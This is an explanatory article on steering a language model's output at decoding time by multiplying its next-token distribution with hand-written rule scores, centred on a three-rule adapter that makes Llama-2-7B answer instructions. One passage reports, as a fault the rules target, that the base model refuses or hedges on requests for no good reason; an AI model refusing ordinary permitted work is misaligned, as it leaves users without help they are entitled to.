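# Product-of-distributions decoding with hand-written token rules

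## How a language model chooses its next token

Product-of-distributions decoding changes what a language model writes without retraining it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. A program computes a second set of probabilities from a few rules written by a person, multiplies each token's two probabilities together, and uses the results to pick the next token.

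The multiplication is an extra step in the procedure that all such models use to generate text. A program splits the text so far into tokens, the model scores every candidate for the next token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Tokens and the vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary.

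Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains by example. The procedure starts with a small set of characters, merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as a single token and rare ones as several. Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) breaks every number into single digits. Other models have larger vocabularies. *AdaptBPE* (2026) gives about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 250,880 for the multilingual model BLOOM.

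The same word can be represented by different tokens, so a rule about a word may need to list several. Llama 2, for example, has one token for "I" with a space before it and another for "I" without the space. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) had to list both in their rule for making "I" rarer in a model's output, described in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*.

The vocabulary also includes a few special tokens that readers never see. One of them, the EOS ("end of sequence") token, ends the response when the program picks it. Like any other token, it has its own probability at every step.

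### From logits to probabilities

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The network condenses the text into one long list of numbers, each token has its own list, and the token's logit measures how well the two lists match (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

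The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next, given $x$.

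Suppose a model has only four tokens to choose from, and the text so far is "It was late, so we went home." The logits below are invented. The temperature and top-p columns show two adjustments explained shortly.

| Next token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.665 |
| The | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
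| (line break) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| (EOS) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0 |

The third column adds up to 31.19, and 20.09 divided by 31.19 is 0.644.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities. The logit for "We" is 1 higher than the logit for "The", which makes "We" 2.718 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. Every token gets a probability above zero, however low its logit, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens includes many that are very unlikely but still possible.

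The probability of a whole text follows from these single steps. It is the product of the next-token probabilities, each one computed from everything that stands before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Such products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. A text of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. This probability is useful mainly for comparing one text with another.

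### Picking one token

The model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and decoding is the process of choosing tokens from these distributions one by one. The two basic methods are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the text so far is "It was late, so we went home.", greedy decoding always writes "We" next, while sampling writes "We" about 64% of the time and ends the text about 3% of the time.

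Greedy decoding tends to produce flat text that falls into loops, since repeating a phrase makes the next repetition more likely. It also does not reliably find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) notes that methods that adjust the distribution step by step generally do not yield the most probable whole text. If the program instead samples each token from the unaltered distribution, the finished text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts, as Aboulalaâ shows with the product formula.

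Plain sampling sometimes picks an implausible token from the tail of the distribution. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token output is then practically certain to contain at least one, and the model has to continue from that mistake.

Two common adjustments deal with this. With temperature, the program divides all the logits by a chosen number before the softmax. A number below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a number above 1 flattens it. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the shape of the distribution, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains is the advantage over keeping a fixed number.

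Temperature and top-p also affect when a text ends. In the table, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of stopping from 3.2% to 0.2%, and a top-p of 0.9 rules out stopping at this step. Both settings depend only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which tokens have them, and neither can change the order of the tokens. They therefore have no effect under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

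### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to answer requests. It continues a request as if it were the opening of a document, so the most probable continuation is whatever tends to follow such an opening in the training text, much of which comes from the internet.

A language model trained only to predict text often follows a request with another request. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a version of GPT-3 trained to do as users ask, OpenAI attributed this to the original model's training, which rewarded predicting the next word on the internet rather than performing the user's task. In OpenAI's sample, the original GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.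 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, compared this to continuing the text of a random webpage in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Hewitt and colleagues give an example in which "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" is followed by "Give me a recipe for cake".

Making the model bigger does not fix this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has 405 billion parameters, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with "George W. Bush", which is correct, but then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

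Chat programs usually wrap a request in markers, short strings that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models tend to repeat these markers. In an online summary of the work, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt writes that a base model typically outputs more questions or more formatting, and that base models "tend to go on and on" because the EOS token does not become the most probable one nearly early enough.

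Some base models usually stop before they reach a length limit. For *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task from the base versions of three newer models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). At most 4.3% of the responses reached the 4,000-token limit in any combination of model and task. They also describe responses that stopped too soon. When asked for a creative solution to the problems of an overworked pre-med student, the Gemma base model added a remark about partial credit for good ideas, as if it were completing an exam question. Coding prompts that ended with the closing mark of a code block often got an empty response.

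Part of this disagreement about whether base models stop probably comes from decoding. Hewitt and colleagues decoded greedily, while Cheng and colleagues sampled. Greedy decoding never picks an EOS token with a steady probability of 3%, but sampling at that probability ends about 95% of texts within a hundred tokens. The models differ too, so decoding is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

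### Two places to change the behaviour

One way to get answers out of a base model is to train it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers the network uses to compute the logits. In instruction tuning, developers train a base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. For the chat version of Llama 2, Meta collected 27,540 such examples, according to *Llama 2*, and scored the model only on predicting the responses. Lambert describes an exercise in which a small model, OLMo 2 1B, at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes garbled formatting. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers properly.

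Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes whole responses, these are scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the chat version of Llama 2, the scores came from two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta trained both on human judgements about which of two responses was better, including more than a million that it collected itself. A newer variant, which Lambert also covers, uses a program to check answers, for example in mathematics, and rewards the correct ones.

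The other way, decoding-time control, leaves the weights alone and changes the distribution after the model has computed it and before the program picks a token. Rewording the prompt also leaves the weights alone, but it changes the text the model continues, not the decoding. Decoding-time control requires no training examples or training run, but it does require access to the logits at every step. Someone who runs an open model has that access, while someone who only receives finished text from a company's server doesn't. The base model itself is unchanged, so switching off the control restores its original behavior.

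Temperature and top-p also act at this point, but they preserve the order of the tokens. They therefore cannot help a base model whose most probable next token starts another question. A hand-written rule can change the order because it makes particular tokens more or less likely. In the example, it can raise the EOS token above "We", so that greedy decoding stops. With only three such rules, Hewitt and colleagues got Llama-2-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, to answer many requests that it would otherwise only have continued.

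## Multiplying two distributions as a soft AND

A rule-based adapter is a set of hand-written rules that a program applies at every step of decoding. Each rule assigns a number to some tokens in the vocabulary. A positive number makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The numbers for one token add up to its rule score, $r(w, x)$, which may depend on the text so far. Most tokens usually have a score of zero.

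To combine the rules with a model, Hewitt and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax, just as the model does with its logits. The result is the rule distribution. They then multiply each token's two probabilities and rescale:

$$p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_u e^{r(u,x)}}, \qquad p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

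The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A program can skip the rule distribution altogether. The base probability is $e^{z_w}$ divided by a total, and the rule probability is $e^{r(w,x)}$ divided by another total. Both totals are the same for every token at this step, so they cancel:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_w + r(w,x)}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + r(u,x)}}$$

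Multiplying the distributions is therefore the same as adding each rule score to the token's logit and applying the softmax once. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that depends on the text so far but not on the token, so the softmax cancels the constant. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) uses the same equivalence to combine several models. The cancellation holds only within a step, because the total for the rules can change from one step to the next. This matters if a program rescales once over whole texts.

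Odds show most directly what a rule does. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(b \mid x)} \times \frac{e^{r(a,x)}}{e^{r(b,x)}}$$

The token's rule factor is $e^{r(w,x)}$. A score of -4 gives a factor of about 0.018, which makes the token about 55 times less likely relative to any token with a score of zero. As with logits, only the differences between scores matter, so two tokens with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other.

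### An example with five tokens

Suppose the text so far is a request wrapped in chat markers, and only five tokens can come next. The most probable is a left angle bracket, which would open another marker. The base probabilities are hypothetical, but the scores of -4 and -5 are the ones Hewitt and colleagues gave two of the tokens.

| Next token | Base | Rule score | Rule factor | Base times factor | Product | Rule distribution | Average |
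|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (left angle bracket) | 0.50 | -4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.253 |
| I | 0.20 | -5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| The | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.483 | 0.331 | 0.240 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.331 | 0.215 |
| (EOS) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.161 | 0.331 | 0.190 |

The fifth column sums to 0.3105, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the product distribution. The bracket's probability falls from 0.50 to about 0.03, and greedy decoding now picks "The".

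The rules also change the probabilities of tokens they do not score. The bracket and "I" together lose about 0.67 of the probability, which the other three tokens share in proportion to their original probabilities. The EOS token, which no rule scores, rises from 0.05 to 0.16, so sampling would return an empty response about one time in six.

Hewitt and colleagues describe the product as a soft AND of the tokens that are likely under each distribution. They contrast it with the average, which is a soft OR because a high probability in one distribution is enough to keep a token likely. In the last column of the table, for example, the bracket is still the most likely token, at 0.25.

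Averaging does much worse over a real vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, of which the rules lower only two, the rule distribution is almost flat, at about 0.00003 per token. Sampling from the average is like tossing a coin at each step to choose between the base model and the rule distribution, so about half the tokens would be drawn almost uniformly at random. Greedy decoding would avoid these random tokens, but the rules would have almost no effect, because even an infinitely strong penalty could lower a token's average probability by only about 0.000016 relative to an unscored token.

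Averaging makes more sense when both distributions come from language models, but it has a related weakness. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* describes the product as the chance of drawing the same token from every distribution. A token drawn from the average may be likely under one distribution but unlikely under the others, and their predictions for the text after it may then be worse (*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025)).

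In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining language models, or prompts for one model, on text generation tasks. The product and similar methods consistently beat averaging token probabilities. None of the experiments used hand-written rules, but the case against averaging is stronger for rules than for models because a rule distribution on its own produces gibberish.

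### Where the AND reading needs care

When every factor is zero or one, the AND is exact. A factor of zero removes a token however probable the base model made it, and the remaining tokens keep their relative odds. In the example, banning the bracket and "I" would leave "The" at 0.50, "Sure" at 0.33 and the EOS token at 0.17. A program could get the same result by sampling from the base model until it drew an allowed token, which would take about three draws on average here. The product is undefined only if the ban covers every token with nonzero base probability, because the normaliser is then zero.

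A finite score cannot rule out a token completely, because e to any finite number is above zero. Suppose the base model gives the bracket a probability of 0.99 and the rule score is still -4. The bracket's product is 0.018 and the other tokens' products total 0.01, so the bracket's probability after normalization is 64%. A token with a small product can still come first if its competitors' products are smaller. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about components inside a network whose outputs multiply in this way.

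"Likely under each distribution" is imprecise. A token stays likely in the product if neither distribution makes it very unlikely compared with the alternatives. Over a real vocabulary, "The" has a probability of only about 0.00003 under the rule distribution, but it does well in the product because nearly every other token has the same rule probability or a lower one. A completely flat rule distribution has no effect, and *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (Razo and Cohen, 2026) treats this as a basic requirement for any second factor that contains no constraint.

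A soft AND can also favor a compromise that neither distribution ranks first. Suppose the base model gives "I", "We" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while a set of rules gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The product ranks "We" first, with 62%. Chan and colleagues tried multiplication on the small model GPT-2 with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two next-token distributions at each step mostly produced names and phrases that were probable after both prompts. "James Baldwin", a probable ending for the author prompt, became improbable.

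The most serious limit concerns tokens that the base model makes extremely unlikely. If "Sure" has a base probability of one in 100 million, a rule score of +4 multiplies it by about 55, to roughly one in two million. Raising it to one half would take a score of about 18.4. But a score of 18.4 would make "Sure" practically certain at a step where its base probability was already 0.001, so one fixed score cannot suit both steps.

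Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, noticed the same difficulty when multiplying language models and proposed a "union" instead, which takes the larger of each token's two probabilities and then rescales. In their example, a model prompted to write as both a human and an alien sounded only like an alien, while the union produced text with traits of both. But the union would not help with a hand-written rule, because nearly every token would get at least the 0.00003 it has under the rule distribution, and close to half the draws would again be almost random.

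### The closest distribution that follows the rules

Multiplication is easy to compute, but there is also a mathematical argument for it. The product strikes the best balance between a high average rule score and staying close to the base model, if Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when $q$ puts a lot of probability on tokens that are very unlikely under $p$, and infinite when $q$ gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under $p$. It is not symmetric, so swapping $q$ and $p$ generally gives a different number.

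Now consider every possible next-token distribution $q$, and look for the one that maximises the expected rule score minus the KL divergence from the base model. Leaving out the text so far to keep the notation short, the two terms combine into one sum:

$$\sum_w q(w)\, r(w) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = -\sum_w q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}}$$

Let $S$ be the sum of $p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}$ over all tokens, which is 0.3105 in the example. The product distribution is $p(w) = p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)} / S$. Replacing $p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}$ with $S\,p(w)$ gives

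$$\log S - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second reaches its minimum of zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The product is therefore the unique best choice.

The five-token example makes this easy to check:

| Distribution | Expected rule score | KL from the base model | Score minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model unchanged | -3.00 | 0 | -3.00 |
| All probability on "The" | 0 | 1.90 | -1.90 |
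| Average of the two distributions | -1.52 | 0.29 | -1.81 |
| Bracket and "I" banned | 0 | 1.20 | -1.20 |
| Product | -0.14 | 1.03 | -1.17 |

Banning the two tokens does almost as well as the product, because scores of -4 and -5 nearly ban them already. The product does slightly better because it leaves them a little probability, which lowers the KL divergence by more than it lowers the rule score.

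Other decoding methods solve problems of the same form. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats each step as choosing a distribution and then a token. The chosen distribution maximises the expected score minus a penalty, and different penalties yield greedy decoding, ordinary sampling and several truncation methods. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is), the unique solution is the softmax of the scores, a standard result that *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) restates. This softmax is the rule distribution itself, and the KL version gives the same solution when the base model is uniform.

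The scores can also come from a trained model. *Length Value Model* (2026) derives the same kind of solution for a model that predicts how much text is still to come after each candidate token. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by an exponential of that prediction shortens the output, and a coefficient sets how far the result may drift from the base model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes a similar objective for whole responses, but does so by changing the model's weights.

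The derivation shows exactly what the product optimises, but it depends on the choice of penalty, and a different penalty would favour a different method. Chan and colleagues derive a family of such results. A weighted product minimises the weighted sum of KL divergences from the combined distribution to each of its inputs, and a weighted average minimises the divergences in the opposite direction. The product is therefore penalised heavily for using a token that either input makes very unlikely, while the average is penalised for missing a token that either input makes likely. Choosing the direction thus amounts to choosing between AND and OR.

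### When the product is Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. For a next token $w$ and some evidence $E$,

$$P(w \mid x, E) \propto P(w \mid x)\, P(E \mid x, w)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling". The second factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if $w$ is the next token. The rule-based product has the same form, and it is Bayes' rule if the rule factors are proportional to a likelihood. The rule factors need not add up to one, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the resulting distribution. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat the language model as the prior (the probabilities before the evidence) and the constraint as the likelihood in products over whole texts.

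In the example, the evidence could be that the finished response is good. A score of -4 for the bracket then means that a good response is about 55 times less likely if the next token is a bracket than if it is "The". One could measure this ratio, but Hewitt and colleagues tuned their scores by trial and error on a set of test instructions. Their product has the form of Bayes' rule, but its results are not guaranteed to be correct posterior probabilities.

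The product distorts the odds when the second distribution repeats information already in the base model. Suppose someone sets the rule factors by counting how often each token opens a good response, and finds "The" 1.5 times as often as "Sure". The base model in the example already gives "The" 1.5 times the probability of "Sure", so the count gives no reason to change those odds. Multiplying still raises them to 2.25, because it counts the general frequency of "The" twice.

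Razo and Cohen state the general problem. Multiplying two posteriors, meaning two distributions that each already combine a prior with some evidence, generally counts the shared prior twice. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once the token is known, dividing by the prior corrects the error:

$$P(w \mid E_1, E_2) \propto \frac{P(w \mid E_1)\, P(w \mid E_2)}{P(w)}$$

For the counted rule, this means dividing each token's frequency in good responses by its probability under the base model. The factors for "The" and "Sure" then come out equal, as they should. Merchant and Levy's method for removing knowledge from a large model includes a similar correction. It multiplies the large model's distribution by the ratio of two small models' distributions, where the first model is trained on text with the knowledge to keep and the second on text with the knowledge to remove. Whatever the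 two small models have in common cancels in the ratio, so only their differences affect the large model.

Double counting can also happen between rules. Two rules that each subtract 2 for the same fault subtract 4 together, which is right only if they respond to separate evidence. Hand-written scores avoid much of the double counting if the person writes them as corrections to a particular base model. A score of -4 for the bracket then means that this model uses the bracket too often, not that brackets are rare in good text.

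### Opinion pools and products of experts

Statisticians studied how to combine distributions long before language models existed. They usually had in mind a panel of human experts who each assign probabilities to the same outcomes and need a single distribution. This problem is known as opinion pooling, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the work on it.

The simplest solution is the linear pool, a weighted average. The logarithmic opinion pool multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each one to a power:

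$$p(w) \propto p_1(w)^{\alpha_1}\, p_2(w)^{\alpha_2}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

The pool gets its name because the logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum of logarithms. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) connected this pool with Bayes' rule. If all the experts learn the same new fact, the result is the same whether each expert updates before the pooling or the panel updates afterwards.

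The rule-based product differs from this pool only in its exponents, which are both 1 and so add up to 2. Exponents of one half would change the probabilities in the five-token example to 0.09, 0.03, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.21. This is the same as halving the rule scores and running the base model at a temperature of 2. The tokens would keep the same ranking, so greedy decoding would pick the same token at this step, but sampling would end the response more often and produce the bracket about three times as often.

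Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain when each version makes sense. If the experts all have the same information and all answer 0.9, the panel should answer 0.9 too. Exponents that add up to one guarantee this. If each expert has private information that supports the same conclusion, the combined evidence is stronger than any one expert's, so the panel's answer should be above 0.9. A plain product of two such opinions on a yes-or-no question gives 0.988.

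A base model and a set of hand-written rules are closer to the case of private information, because the model's probabilities reflect what usually follows in text and the rules reflect what a person wants from a response. Another, simpler reason to keep both exponents at 1 is that an adapter with no rules then leaves the base model's distribution unchanged, whereas exponents of one half would flatten it.

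Dekoninck and colleagues prove that the distribution with the smallest total KL divergence to two others is their product with exponents of one half, not the plain product. When they add a classifier (a model that scores text for some attribute), they subtract the KL divergence to the uniform distribution, which removes the flattening caused by those exponents and restores the full product.

Machine learning researchers usually call this method a product of experts, after Hinton's (1999) *Products of Experts*. The paper proposed multiplying several models of the same data and rescaling the result, so that each model could handle a single constraint. For sentences, one "expert" might cover tense agreement and another the agreement in number between subject and verb. A sentence that breaks either constraint gets a low probability, even if it fully satisfies the other. Averaging cannot achieve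 this because it makes distributions vaguer, whereas multiplying can produce a distribution sharper than any of the originals.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, adds that an expert can waste much of its probability on bad outcomes, as long as the other experts waste theirs on different ones. This explains how a crude hand-written rule can work. The rule distribution spreads nearly all its probability over tokens that would be nonsense in context, but the base model already makes those tokens very unlikely. The base model puts too much probability on a few tokens, such as the bracket, and the rules make those less likely.

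Hinton also describes a way to sample from the product. Each expert draws an outcome independently, and all of them draw again until their outcomes match. In the five-token example, the outcomes match about one time in ten. With 32,000 tokens and the same two penalties, they would match about one time in 100,000, so a program computes the product directly.

Hinton trained his experts together on data, whereas earlier research on opinion pools mostly looked for the best weights for experts that were already finished. Hand-written rules are closer to the earlier setting because nobody trains them. Applying them to one token at a time also avoids the main difficulty in Hinton's work, which was computing the normaliser. For images or whole sentences, the normaliser is a sum over every possible image or sentence, which is too many terms to add up. For a single next token, it has one term per vocabulary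 entry, and a computer can add 32,000 terms almost instantly.

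## A three-rule adapter that makes a base model answer instructions

Hewitt and colleagues wrote the best-known rule-based adapter, which has three rules, for Llama-2-7B. They suspected that a base model needs only a very simple change to its next-token distributions to follow instructions, and that a person could therefore write the change by hand. The adapter takes about 20 lines of Python, and nothing in it refers to the subject of any instruction.

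### The rules and their scores

The EOS rule makes the EOS token more likely as the response gets longer. A second rule adds fixed scores to 15 tokens at every step. The repetition rule lowers the score of every token already in the response. In the table, $i$ is the number of response tokens written so far.

| Token | Rule score | Rule factor |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 15i/250 | grows from 1 to about 3 million |
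| "should" | -6 | 0.0025 |
| "I" (with or without a space before it) | -5 | 0.0067 |
| Left angle bracket (with or without a space), vertical bar | -4 | 0.018 |
| "We", "What" | -3 | 0.050 |
| Asterisk, hyphen, one hash sign, two hash signs, three spaces, line break, exclamation mark | +1 | 2.7 |
| Any token already used | -1.5 | 0.22 |

The fixed penalties target two habits of the base model. It tends to copy the chat markers, which contain the angle bracket and the vertical bar. It also refuses requests for no good reason or hedges, as in "I don't know", and these responses tend to contain "I", "We" and "should". The paper gives no reason for penalizing "What", but a base model that follows one question with another would often start the second with that word.

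The list includes "We" and "What" without a leading space, so these two penalties apply mainly at the start of a line. "We" in the middle of a sentence is a different token, with a score of zero. The list includes "should" only with a leading space, so its score applies mainly in the middle of a line.

Six of the seven tokens with a score of +1 help format a response in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. The seventh is the exclamation mark, labelled "for positivity" in a code comment. A token with a score of +1 becomes more likely than an unscored one only if its original probability is more than 37% of the other's.

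During development, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that the base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it, without adding anything useful or ending properly. The repetition rule addresses this by penalizing every token already used, including "the", commas and full stops. The penalty is the same for the tenth use as for the second.

Under greedy decoding, this blunt rule changes nothing when the model is confident, which limits the damage it can do to grammar. A used token with a base probability above 82% stays ahead of every unscored token even after the penalty. A less probable one can be overtaken by an unused token at least 22% as probable. The penalty therefore acts mostly where several next tokens are plausible. It also does little to stop a loop that has already started, because the model is confident of each next token, so the EOS rule has to end the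 response.

### When the response ends

Greedy decoding ends the response at the first step where the EOS token has the highest product of base probability and rule factor. Let $p_{\text{top}}$ be the base probability of its strongest competitor and $s$ that competitor's rule score. The EOS token wins when

$$p_{\text{EOS}}\, e^{15i/250} > p_{\text{top}}\, e^{s}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $i$ gives

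$$i > \frac{250}{15}\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{EOS}}} + s\right)$$

Suppose the competitor has a base probability of 0.5 and a score of zero, and the EOS token has a base probability of 0.0001. The ratio of the two probabilities is 5,000, and its natural logarithm is about 8.52. Multiplying that by 250/15 gives about 142, which is the token where the response ends.

If the response already contains the competitor, $s$ is -1.5 and the end comes 25 tokens earlier, at about token 117. The repetition rule also helps end the response, because it penalizes repeated tokens but never EOS, which cannot appear in an unfinished response.

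The penalty cuts the competitor's product from 0.5 to 0.11. The full 25 tokens apply only if no unused token has a product above 0.11. An unused token with a base probability of 0.2, for example, would become the strongest competitor, and the EOS token would overtake it at about token 127.

The next table shows how quickly the condition loosens. Its last two columns give the lowest base probability at which the EOS token beats a competing token with a base probability of 0.5.

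| Tokens written | EOS score | EOS factor | Competitor unused | Competitor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 3 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 6 | 403 | 0.0012 | 0.00028 |
| 150 | 9 | 8,103 | 0.00006 | 0.000014 |
| 200 | 12 | 162,755 | 0.000003 | 0.0000007 |

The factor doubles about every 12 tokens, but responses still tend to end after a finished sentence or paragraph, because the base model gives EOS a much higher probability there than in the middle of a phrase. In the earlier example, "It was late, so we went home.", the logit for "We" is 3 higher than the logit for EOS. After token 50, the EOS rule alone would end a response there, while ending it mid-sentence might take another hundred tokens or more.

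Sampling would give different response lengths than greedy decoding. If the EOS token's base probability stayed at 0.0001, about half of all sampled responses would end within 100 tokens under the EOS rule alone. Hewitt and colleagues chose their scores for greedy decoding, so anyone who samples would probably need the EOS score to rise more slowly.

### Where the code differs from the description

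Hewitt and colleagues also print their adapter's code, which does not quite match their description. The most important difference is in the repetition rule. They describe it as a penalty on tokens in the response so far, but in the code the set of used tokens seems to start at the user's instruction, and so also to include the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Words from the instruction would then have a score of -1.5 from the first step. This would make the model less likely to continue "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake", because every word before "cake" is already in the set. But it would also penalise words that a good answer needs, such as the name of the dish.

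The marker contains an angle bracket, vertical bars and a line break, so these tokens also get the penalty from the start. The bracket's total becomes -5.5, which lowers its probability relative to an unscored token by a factor of about 245 instead of 55. For the line break, the penalty of -1.5 outweighs the bonus of +1, so a rule meant to encourage line breaks would slightly discourage them in every response.

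The score for "What" is -3 in the paper's list of weights but -5 in the code. The resulting probability multipliers differ by a factor of 7.4, which could change the first word of some responses. The win rates presumably come from the code.

The EOS rule also has a gap because the code applies it only while the response has between 1 and 249 tokens. At token 250 the score falls from almost 15 to zero and stays there until a second condition sets it to 100 after token 1,024. A response that got past token 249 could therefore run on for hundreds of tokens. Hewitt and colleagues note the bug in a comment and say all their responses ended before token 250, so it did not affect the results.

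That comment also implies that none of the adapter's responses was longer than 250 words, whatever the instruction asked for, because every word takes at least one token. To get a long essay, a user would first have to reduce the slope of the EOS rule.

### How the test worked

After finalizing the rules on a separate set of instructions, Hewitt and colleagues tested them with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares two models' responses to 805 instructions. For each instruction, a language-model judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the first model's response is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The average of these probabilities is the first model's win rate, so 50% means that the judge rates the two models equally.

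The judge tends to prefer longer responses. When Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to be concise or to be verbose, its win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

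Here $\theta$ is the model's quality relative to its opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta$, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ set how much length and difficulty matter for this pair of models. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's response if both responses had the same length. The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

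AlpacaEval normally uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Hewitt and colleagues instead used Llama-2-7B after instruction tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully selected pairs of instructions and responses. Their win rates therefore measure how close the rules come to ordinary instruction tuning of the same model, and are not comparable with figures from the public AlpacaEval leaderboard.

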